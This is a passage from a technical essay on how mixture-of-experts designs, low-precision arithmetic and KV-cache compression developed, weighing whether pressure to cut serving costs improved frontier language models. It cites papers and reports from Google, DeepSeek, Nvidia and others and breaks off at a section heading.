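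In one experiment, the number of experts rose to 4,096 while the computation per word stayed roughly constant. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than for a model that had only four experts and used all of them. The model with 4,096 experts also slightly outperformed the best previously published model after the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the computation per word. It trained for 15 hours on 16 chips, while the earlier model took 59 hours on 32.

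Google's next papers continued in this direction. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a 600-billion-parameter model to translate 100 languages into English. They called training efficiency one of the most important practical challenges, but also mentioned efficient inference as a benefit. Training the model took 22 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 22 years. Their best dense model had only 2.3 billion parameters, but took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well.

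Fedus and colleagues described the number of parameters as something to increase separately from computation, and reported that their models learned up to seven times as fast as dense ones on the same hardware. They treated deployment as a secondary concern, calling it "inconvenient" to deploy models with billions or trillions of parameters and suggesting that these be distilled into small dense models. When they distilled a model of 3.8 billion parameters, the resulting model was about a twentieth of the size but kept only about 30% of the larger model's improvement. They would be unlikely to have recommended giving up most of that improvement if they had designed the larger model to be cheap to serve.

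GLaM was the first of these models to come with a prominent claim about inference. It used about half as many operations per token as GPT-3 and a third of the energy in training, and it scored higher on average across 29 tests. Part of the energy saving came from newer chips and better software, not from the mixture-of-experts design. For a fairer comparison, Du and colleagues trained dense models on the same data. At larger sizes, the mixture-of-experts models did better for the same computation per token. But Du and colleagues warned that the extra parameters require more chips, which raises the serving cost, especially when traffic is low.

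Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) measured the training saving in *DeepSpeed-MoE* by training dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same 300 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters and 52 billion in total matched a dense model with 6.7 billion, using about a fifth of the training computation. But they described fast inference for such models as "challenging and unsolved" and knew of no system designed for it.

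The record therefore suggests that researchers wanted more capacity for each unit of training computation and left serving for later. The main exception is Eigen and colleagues, who said they wanted to keep computation low after training. But they discussed the computation needed to run a network in general, and reported no serving costs or waiting times.

### Why serving was the harder half

Training batches are large enough to keep every expert in use. GLaM trained on up to a million tokens at a time, so each of the 64 experts in a layer received about 31,000.

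A model has far fewer tokens to divide among its experts at each step in serving than in training. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese company's flagship model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert always runs. When 256 users are each waiting for their next token, each of the 256 experts receives only eight tokens on average. Moving an expert's parameters for so few tokens wastes energy as well as time. Dean told Latent Space that moving a parameter across a chip can take about a thousand times as much energy as multiplying by it.

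All the experts also have to be in memory, because the next token could need any of them. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would fill about 1.3 TB. That is nearly ten times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, although DeepSeek-V3 does only about half as many operations per token.

With a single user, the chips read only the weights that the token needs, so the model can be fast. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, pointed out that this advantage shrinks when the model serves more users at once, in a discussion of Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. In DeepSeek-V3, one token uses about 3% of the selectable experts in a layer, but 32 tokens together would use about 64% of them if experts were chosen evenly and at random. Serving 32 users at once would then cut the weights read per token by a factor of only about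 1.6 for these experts, compared with 32 for a dense model.

The full benefit comes with much larger batches. A dense model on a chip like the H200 reaches its best batch size at about 206 users. A mixture-of-experts model needs more by the ratio of total to active parameters:

best batch size ≈ 206 × (671 ÷ 37) ≈ 3,700 users

This leaves out attention and the time spent sending tokens between chips, but it shows why the design favours companies with heavy traffic. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes generating answers on at least 320 chips, most of which hold one expert per layer, and acknowledges that a setup this large could burden small teams. Dean said the fast links between Google's chips helped make models with many experts practical to serve.

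According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. It is typically weaker than the first dense model and stronger than the second, so neither comparison shows which design is better value. Rajbhandari and colleagues compared models of equal quality. Using a purpose-built serving system and a design that needed fewer parameters, they made mixture-of-experts inference up to 4.5 times faster and nine times cheaper than dense inference. Pressure to serve models cheaply thus helped make the design usable several years after researchers had developed it for training.

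### GPT-4 and Arrakis

OpenAI has never published the design of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Leaks and press reports that year described a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts. Two experts would process each token, using about 280 billion of the parameters.

SemiAnalysis argued that this sparsity made GPT-4 practical to sell. It calculated that eight H100 chips could not serve a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, and that the practical limit for such a system was around 300 billion feed-forward parameters. If the reports are right, the design let OpenAI offer a larger model than it could otherwise have served at a tolerable speed, which is one way cheaper serving can improve the strongest models.

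It doesn't follow that OpenAI chose the design for that reason. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) put the cost of training at around $63 million. A dense model of the same total size would have needed more than six times as many operations on the same text, which would have cost perhaps $400 million. A laboratory with no customers would have wanted that saving too. The same leak put GPT-4's inference cost at three times that of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, while the active parameters alone would suggest about 1.6 times. It attributed the difference to larger clusters of chips and lower utilization, which Du and colleagues had warned about.

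Arrakis is a clearer example of a company pursuing sparsity to save on serving. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, October 2023) reported that OpenAI began work on the model in late 2022, as ChatGPT became popular, and that it would have let the company run the chatbot less expensively. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted Arrakis to be as capable as GPT-4 and made its design partly sparse. Training began in spring 2023, but the model did not perform well enough, and the company's leaders cancelled it after a month of attempted fixes. The team then worked on a faster version of GPT-4.

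If GPT-4 was already sparse, sparsity alone can't explain why Arrakis would have been cheaper, so Arrakis must have been sparser, smaller or different in some other way. In any case, the reported goal was to match GPT-4's performance at a lower price. Success would have let more people use a model that good, but it wouldn't have made the strongest models better, except perhaps by freeing chips for research. OpenAI may also have reused some of the work in later models.

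### DeepSeek's two savings

DeepSeek presented savings on training and serving together. Its report on DeepSeek-V2 (2024) compared that model, with 236 billion parameters and 21 billion active, to the company's earlier dense model with 67 billion. V2 was stronger, cost 42.5% less to train on the same amount of text, and could generate up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time. Much of the serving gain came from a compressed form of attention that reduced the KV cache by 93.3%, not from the mixture-of-experts design. Judging by the operation count alone, going from 67 to 21 billion active parameters should have cut the training cost by about 69%. Some of the difference between that and the reported 42.5% probably came from moving tokens between chips.

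DeepSeek-V3 used the same approach on a larger scale. Training takes roughly 6 operations per active parameter for each token, so training its 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as many. DeepSeek reported that the run used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

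That figure became famous as the price of a leading AI model, but it covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said it leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure is an assumed rent for the chips, so it also doesn't show what the company spent on staff or on buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, V3 cost tens of millions of dollars to develop.

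DeepSeek still used one training run on a modest budget to produce a model that it reported to be competitive with leading closed models such as GPT-4o. A dense model using the same number of training operations would have had to be far smaller or be trained on far less text.

### How sparse models have become

By 2026 the mixture-of-experts design was standard among large models with public weights. Digital Applied's *MoE Architecture in 2026* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as having 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. The article, from a marketing agency, also says that every frontier model except Anthropic's Claude is a mixture of experts. That claim is less certain, because the article's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are rumours and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's design.

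| Model | Year of report | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | 2021 | 1,571 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| GLaM | 2021 | 1,200 | 96.6 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 | 32 | 3.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 309 | 15 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |

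Models have become sparser since GLaM, but none is nearly as sparse as Switch-C, the largest model that Fedus and colleagues trained. Switch-C's results suggest that this may be because a model needs enough computation per token as well as enough parameters. It scored 87.7 on a reading comprehension test, while a related model with a quarter of the parameters and about ten times the computation per token scored 89.6, though the two predicted text about equally well.

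More recent studies still favour sparsity, with diminishing returns. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, found in small experiments that adding experts kept reducing the error when the number of active parameters stayed the same. It estimated that a model with eight times as many experts as it uses per token needs 1.69 times as much training computation as one with 48 times as many to reach the same error, while a model with 32 times as many needs only 1.15 times as much. Moonshot stopped at 48 because greater sparsity would have complicated its infrastructure. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that the best level of sparsity for a given training budget rises with the size of the model. It also found that denser models did better on reading comprehension at the same prediction error, which is consistent with Switch-C's weakness.

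Mixture-of-experts therefore began as academic work unrelated to serving, and was then developed mainly to train larger models. It has also improved models at the frontier. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes the family as sparse mixture-of-experts models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models when it came out. The report can't show that a dense Gemini would have been worse, but the controlled comparisons at Google and Microsoft found clear gains for the same training computation. This is good evidence that efficiency improves the best models, but much weaker evidence that pressure to cut serving costs does. That pressure mattered mainly later, when companies had to make these models practical to sell.

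## Did low-precision arithmetic move from serving into training?

Unlike the mixture-of-experts design, which went from training to serving, low-precision arithmetic seems to have moved partly from serving into training. Google was serving models with 8-bit numbers by 2015, almost a decade before DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit arithmetic. But the step from 32 bits to 16 came from training, and much of what engineers needed for 8-bit and 4-bit training had no counterpart in serving.

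### Scale, round, store

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. The software multiplies a group of numbers by a scale factor to fit them into the range of the smaller format, then rounds each one to the nearest value the format can represent. It stores the scale factor with the results so that the chip can later undo the scaling.

An 8-bit integer format has 256 evenly spaced values. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for an exponent, which puts the values close together near zero and further apart as they get larger. The 4-bit floating-point format on Nvidia's chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives (Nvidia, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025).

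Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.3, 0.12 and 1.2. Multiplying by 5 gives 4.5, −1.5, 0.6 and 6, which round to 4, −1.5, 0.5 and 6. Dividing by 5 then gives 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and 1.2, close to the originals. If the group also contains an outlier of 12, the scale factor has to fall from 5 to 0.5 to fit it in, and the first four weights come back as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

Large models regularly produce such outliers, especially in their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. One remedy is to give each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its group. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16, each with an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number.

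In the earlier example, storing the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its weights to 70 GB and the time per step to 8.8 milliseconds. At 4 bits, ignoring the scale factors, the weights take 35 GB and a step takes 4.4 milliseconds. A single user's maximum speed rises from about 57 tokens a second at 16 bits to almost 230 at 4 bits. Decode gets faster even if the chip converts each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying, because its speed is limited by reading the weights.

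Quantizing only the weights doesn't speed up ordinary training, which is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chip multiplies faster only if both inputs have fewer bits, so a developer has to quantize the activations as well.

Quantizing a model is easiest after training. If that degrades the model too much, developers can use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training. The software keeps a precise copy of every weight but rounds it before each forward pass, so the error reflects how the rounded model will behave. It then updates the precise copy as if no rounding had taken place. The model learns weights that still work after rounding, but training is no faster if the multiplications still run at higher precision. Low-precision training saves time by having the chip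 do those multiplications in fewer bits.

### A chip built for voice search

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers discussed special chips for their data centres as early as 2006, but decided against them because the few programs that could use one could run almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would require Google to double its data centres, which would have been very expensive with ordinary processors.

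Google responded with a high-priority project aimed at building a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. The team designed, tested and deployed the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in 15 months. It was for inference only, and Google bought GPUs for training.

Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the designers could fit 65,536 multipliers on the chip. The chip ran Google's own applications 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time. Low precision accounts for only part of the speedup. The applications also had tight time limits because users were waiting for answers, and the GPUs performed poorly under those limits.

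A chip built to make voice search affordable was soon running AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go and one of the most advanced AI systems of its day. One of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues measured on the chip came from AlphaGo.

Google announced a second TPU in 2017 that could train models as well as serve them. For training, it used a 16-bit floating-point format instead of the first chip's 8-bit integers. The work on serving helped training mainly by giving Google a team that could design such chips and the software to run them. Google trained its large mixture-of-experts models, from GShard to Gemini, on later TPUs. By the time of Dean's interview with Latent Space, Google was designing chips and models together and trying to predict what machine learning would need two to six years ahead.

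Here the pressure to serve models cheaply did contribute to frontier models. In Pilz and colleagues' framework, it improved the price performance of hardware (f_h), which then allowed researchers to develop new algorithms. It is harder to argue that frontier models depended on this pressure, because OpenAI trained its leading models on Nvidia's GPUs, which were useful for training before Google had its own chip.

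### One format for training and serving

In 2024, Character.AI, a chatbot company that Shazeer co-founded after leaving Google, described training its models in 8-bit integers. It used the same format for weights, activations and the KV cache, according to Best of AI's *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI*. The company said it trained this way because it was more efficient and because users then got exactly the model it had trained, with no rounding added afterwards.

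Character.AI reported that it had cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022, and that buying the same service from leading commercial providers would have cost at least 13.5 times as much. Both figures reflect all of its changes, which also included shrinking the KV cache more than twentyfold and reusing stored conversations 95% of the time. Going from 16 bits to 8 only halves the memory each number takes, so most of the saving must have come from other changes.

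Character.AI clearly changed how it trained its models to make them cheaper to serve. But it published no comparison with 16-bit versions, and it built the models for entertaining conversation rather than to set records, so its account is better evidence of why it trained this way than of how doing so affects the strongest models.

### From 32 bits to 16, then to 8

Training had moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic for reasons unrelated to serving. Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues at Nvidia and Baidu described the method in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). They wanted to train larger networks with less memory and time.

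Rounding causes a problem in training that doesn't arise in serving, because training changes each weight in tiny steps. In the 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. "Mixed Precision Training" describes a solution, which is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights to collect the small changes while doing the multiplications in 16 bits. The method also multiplies the training error by a constant, so that small gradients don't round to zero, and divides the gradients by the same constant before changing the weights.

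DeepSeek built on that work when it trained V3 in 8 bits. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it gave each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale factor. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and DeepSeek's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a preliminary test that added up 4,096 products, the largest error was almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial totals to more precise registers after every 128 products. It kept attention, the routers for the experts, a few other sensitive parts and master copies of the weights at higher precision.

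DeepSeek tested its low-precision training method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on V3. The loss, or error in predicting text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek considered this difference no more than random variation between runs.

Years of serving models in 8-bit precision had not produced a ready-made method for training them that way. DeepSeek noted that quantization for inference had progressed greatly, but few groups had used low precision successfully in large training runs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says that Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but that no large open model had used it before V3. In *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), researchers who had doubted 8-bit training took DeepSeek's custom code as confirmation that earlier methods had not been economical.

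In theory, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed of the multiplications, but the gain for a whole training run is smaller. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model that a self-described "poor lab" trained on consumer graphics cards for about $5,000. The lab did 72% of the computation in 8 bits. Doubling the speed of that part alone would speed up training by a factor of 1.56. The lab measured a factor of 1.36 at 1.7 billion parameters, or 1.34 after allowing for the slight loss of quality.

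If V3 got a similar speed-up, 8-bit arithmetic saved DeepSeek about a million chip hours, or $2 million at the rental price it assumed. This is useful, but much less than the roughly fivefold saving that Rajbhandari and colleagues measured for mixture-of-experts models of equal quality. A lab with $5,000 and no chatbot to run also found 8-bit arithmetic worthwhile, so the cost of training was reason enough to use it.

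### Training in 4 bits

Nvidia introduced NVFP4 in June 2025 as a format for efficient inference. By September it had used the format to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the longest 4-bit training run that anyone had documented publicly. The sequence looks like a move from serving into training, and the recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* supports that only in part. It has four main ingredients:

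- **Sensitive layers stay at 16 bits.** These make up about 15% of the network, most of them at the end. When Nvidia put every layer in 4 bits, training failed.
- **A transform spreads out the outliers.** The software adds and subtracts the numbers in a group in fixed patterns, with some signs flipped at random. A group of 12, 0, 0 and 0 can become 6, 6, 6 and 6, which a 4-bit format handles easily. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the answer unchanged.
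- **Weights share scale factors in square blocks.** The backward pass reads each table of weights sideways, and square blocks ensure that it uses the same rounded numbers as the forward pass.
- **Gradients round at random.** A value of 2.3 becomes 2 with a probability of 70% and 3 with a probability of 30%. Individual errors are larger, but they average out, whereas always rounding to the nearest value can push the weights in one direction for the whole run.

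Engineers were already using similar transforms, or rotations, to quantize finished models. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) lists them among the common strategies. The transforms came from inference research, but the square blocks and random rounding are for the backward pass, which serving doesn't have. Nvidia's chips round 4-bit numbers at random in hardware, so their designers probably had training in mind well before the company announced the format.

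The 4-bit model, which has 12 billion parameters, scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while an 8-bit version scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model averaged higher in mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) but lower in programming (56.7% against 59.5%). Its loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit version's for most of the training run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Nvidia's newest chips multiply 4-bit numbers two or three times as fast as 8-bit ones, but the company was studying accuracy and did not report how much time the run saved.

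Nvidia used the method again for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Super has 120 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens of text. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. To check how much 4-bit training had harmed Ultra, at each of three points in training the company switched a copy to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The copies' loss was on average less than 0.4% better. Since each copy started from weights trained in 4 bits, the test could miss harm that had already built up.

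Full-length comparisons show larger gaps. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Bits compared | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test models, 16 and 230 billion parameters | about 1 | 8 and 16 | under 0.25% |
| Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model | 10 | 4 and 8 | slightly over 1.5% |
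| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | 1 | 4 and 16 | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | 1 | 4 and 16 | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 | 4 and 16 | under 0.4% (from short 16-bit runs) |

Nvidia sells chips whose main attraction is fast 4-bit arithmetic, so it has an interest in showing that 4-bit training works. Others have tried it too. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) covers 4-bit training on Huawei's chips, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, and *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) covers a model with 124 billion. In the larger experiment, both 4-bit recipes tested still did measurably worse than 16-bit training.

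DeepSeek used 4 bits for a different purpose in *DeepSeek-V4*, which it said was to speed up deployment. Late in the process, it added quantization-aware training, which rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits and then converts them to 8 bits for the multiplication. This stage therefore runs no faster than ordinary 8-bit training. The multiplications are no faster in serving either, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one at the same peak speed as two 8-bit numbers. However, the 4-bit weights take up less memory whenever the model generates text, including during rollouts.

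Nvidia's and DeepSeek's models don't show whether 4-bit training has made the strongest models better. Nvidia describes Ultra as on a par with other open models, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed ones. The leading American laboratories haven't said what precision they train in.

### How low precision can go

Kumar and colleagues tried to work out the best precision for a fixed training budget. They trained 465 small models and found that they could treat lost precision as lost parameters:

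effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The formula has a cube because there are three sources of loss: the weights, the activations and the KV cache. Suppose γ is 4, which gives a best precision close to the paper's. A model's effective size is then 95% of its actual size at 16 bits, 65% at 8 bits and 25% at 4 bits. If the cost of each operation falls in proportion to the number of bits, the budget for a 16-bit model pays for one twice as large at 8 bits or four times as large at 4. Relative to the actual size of the 16-bit model, the effective sizes are 0.95 at 16 bits, 1.29 at 8 and 1.01 at 4, so 8 bits is the best of the three.

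Their own estimate was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. They concluded that 16-bit training was wasteful but that precision might have to stay at 4 bits or above, because below that models would need to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding.

They also found that rounding a finished model hurts it more if it has trained on more text, and that past some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse. This would be a problem for companies that train small models on far more text than is usual for their size, then round them to serve them cheaply. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual recommendation.

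Later work has weakened both findings. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one, SmolLM3, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens and jumped only when the developers began to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. When they repeated Kumar's experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, the damage grew more slowly in one model and hardly at all in another. They argue that the original schedule had misled Kumar and colleagues, and that developers can limit the damage by choosing a better schedule or by averaging several versions of the model.

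The 8-bit optimum appears to depend on how Kumar and colleagues rounded the numbers. According to *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), it came mainly from using a single scale factor for a whole table of activations, which makes rounding sensitive to outliers. With finer scaling, 4 bits can be better. According to *Quartet* (2025), 4-bit training might have been optimal for popular models such as Llama 3.

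Studies agree less about what happens as training budgets grow. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar's formula fits low-precision floating-point training poorly and that the best precision rises with the computation available. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*. In their account, part of the damage acts like a loss of parameters or data, which a developer can offset with a larger model or more text. Another part remains however long training lasts, because weights keep jumping between two rounded values and gradients stay slightly biased. This fixed part matters more as added computation reduces every other source of error. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, by contrast, the fitted gap between 4 and 16 bits shrank as computation increased, though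 it didn't disappear.

All these formulas are based on small models. The longest run that Kim and colleagues trained themselves used 35.8 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. One 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits trained normally for 300 billion tokens before it failed.

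The best 4-bit recipe that Kim and colleagues tested raised the loss of a 430-million-parameter model from 3.245 to 3.280, about ten times the increase that 8-bit training caused in *Puro-2B*. Allowing for the increase in *Puro-2B* lowered the effective training speed by about 1.5%. If the penalty grows in proportion to the increase in loss, 4-bit training lowers effective speed by roughly 15%, and probably more in large models, which need more extra computation to make up the same amount of loss. With multiplications two or three times as fast as at 8 bits, 4-bit training can still be faster overall. But developers can halve the number of bits only twice more.

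## What did cheaper attention and faster text generation make possible?

Developers have few bits left to remove from each number, but they have found other ways to shrink the KV cache. The cache stores information about earlier tokens, which a model rereads for every token it writes. DeepSeek's newest model stores 437 times less per token than its first, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and only a small part of that reduction comes from using fewer bits.

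### What the cache holds

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of each earlier token, which gives a score for how relevant that token is. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer adds up the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different learned weights, and each of the parallel copies is a head. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the system stores them instead of computing them again:

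bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each head stores one key and one value per token. At 16 bits, a model with 80 layers and 64 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide, stores 2.6 MB for each token, or 262 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. That is almost twice the 140 GB that the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up. At 8 TB a second, reading the cache adds 33 milliseconds to every token, on top of 17.5 for the weights. With 8 key-value heads, the cache shrinks to 33 GB and reading it adds 4 milliseconds.

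### Sharing keys and values

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, described the problem as a ratio. During decode, the number of memory reads per arithmetic operation grows roughly as

n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d is the width of the model's internal representation of a token, and b is the number of texts in the batch. A provider can reduce the second term by serving more users at once, but the first term remains. Shazeer's remedy was multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own queries but all of them share one set of keys and values. With h heads, this divides the first term by h.

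Shazeer tested the method on a translation model with eight heads, and used the parameters it saved to widen the feed-forward layers. The method cut the time for one decode step on 1,024 sentences from 47 milliseconds to 3.9, making decode twelve times faster. Training became only 2% faster, with each step taking 425 milliseconds instead of 433, and Shazeer presented the method purely as a way to speed up decode. Quality fell slightly: the score on a standard measure of translation went from 26.7 to 26.5, and the perplexity of a separate language model, where lower is better, rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Reducing the translation model from eight heads to one did more harm, lowering its score to 25.8.

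Larger models had more trouble. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, found that models trained from scratch with multi-query attention had frequent jumps in their training error, and then failed altogether when the team trained them further on long inputs. Their compromise, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group its own keys and values. They also showed how to convert a finished model. They averaged the keys and values within each group, then continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. They tried this on T5, a family of Google models, using summarization, translation and question answering:

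| Model | Attention | Average score | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large | Multi-head | 46.0 | 0.37 |
| T5 XXL | Multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5 XXL | Multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5 XXL | Grouped-query, 8 groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |

A provider limited to 0.4 seconds per example would previously have had to serve the smaller T5 Large. With grouped-query attention, it could serve T5 XXL, which scored more than a point higher and took less time. This comparison is a controlled measurement of the performance effect at a fixed serving cost. As with Google's distilled speech recogniser, the technique improved the best model a provider could afford to serve, but the model with ordinary attention still had the highest score. Ainslie and colleagues cautioned that the automatic scores they used for summaries are flawed, so the true loss of quality on long outputs could be larger or smaller.

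### Compressing the cache and reading less of it

With latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, the model learns to compress the keys and values of all its heads into one short list, rather than making the heads share them directly. The system caches only this list. In DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, the list has 576 numbers and takes 1,152 bytes per layer (*GQLA*, 2026). Over 61 layers this comes to 70 KB per token, while ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would need about 4 MB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* compares the 70 KB with two models that use grouped-query attention, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 328 KB and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 516 KB. DeepSeek says it chose the design to support long contexts and make inference cheaper.

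Latent attention also uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. The formulas in *GQLA* give about 242 operations for each byte of latent cache the chip reads, compared with 16 for grouped-query attention with the same number of heads and eight groups. A chip like the H200 needs about 206 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so latent attention comes close to fully using both its arithmetic units and its memory bandwidth.

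Even a compressed cache grows with every token, and so does the work of scoring all of it. The simplest solution is to keep only a window of recent tokens, but DeepSeek's engineers warn that this harms reasoning over long texts. DeepSeek's V3.2 used sparse attention, which keeps all the tokens but reads only some of them. A small network called an indexer, which needs little compute, scores the earlier tokens, and full attention then runs only on the highest-scoring ones.

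*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that combines two kinds of attention layer. One kind merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one and uses an indexer to choose which merged entries to read. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. Both also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek said its purpose went beyond lower prices, arguing that the computing resources attention needs for long texts were holding back both long tasks and longer reasoning.

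With V4.1-Flash, in September 2026, DeepSeek returned to the cost of deployment. Its concern was agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Every call adds to the text that the model has to keep in view. The new design saves memory in several ways at once:

- Some layers compute a full set of cache entries, and later layers reuse them. A later layer can choose afresh which entries to read, or it can reuse an earlier layer's choice as well.
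- Most of the cache uses about 4 bits per number. DeepSeek kept the window of recent tokens at 8 bits because rounding affected it more.
- In the second half of the network, the first indexer scores the whole text and later ones search only a shortlist. In DeepSeek's example, the shortlist has 16,384 positions, from which each later indexer picks 512.

The cache takes 890 bytes per token, plus a fixed amount for the window of recent tokens. The computation for each new token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to one million.

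The model also uses half the usual compute to process prompts. The last 20 of its 40 layers take the long-range part of their cache from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens only need to go through the first 20 layers. The model therefore uses 8 billion active parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. Ordinary training doesn't get this saving because the model has to predict what follows every token, which requires running every token through all 40 layers.

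Sparse attention, by contrast, helps with training because it reduces arithmetic as well as memory reads. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

| Attention | Model | Cache per token | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 64 heads | 80-layer example | 2.6 MB | 2,600 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 328 GB |
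| Latent | DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| Compressed and sparse | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The last column shows how much memory each model would use if it could handle a text that long. The loss of quality at each step is harder to establish, because developers stopped publishing comparisons as clean as those of Shazeer and Ainslie. DeepSeek calls the loss from its 4-bit cache marginal. V4.1-Flash did better overall than V4-Flash, but it also has almost twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

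### Drafting and checking

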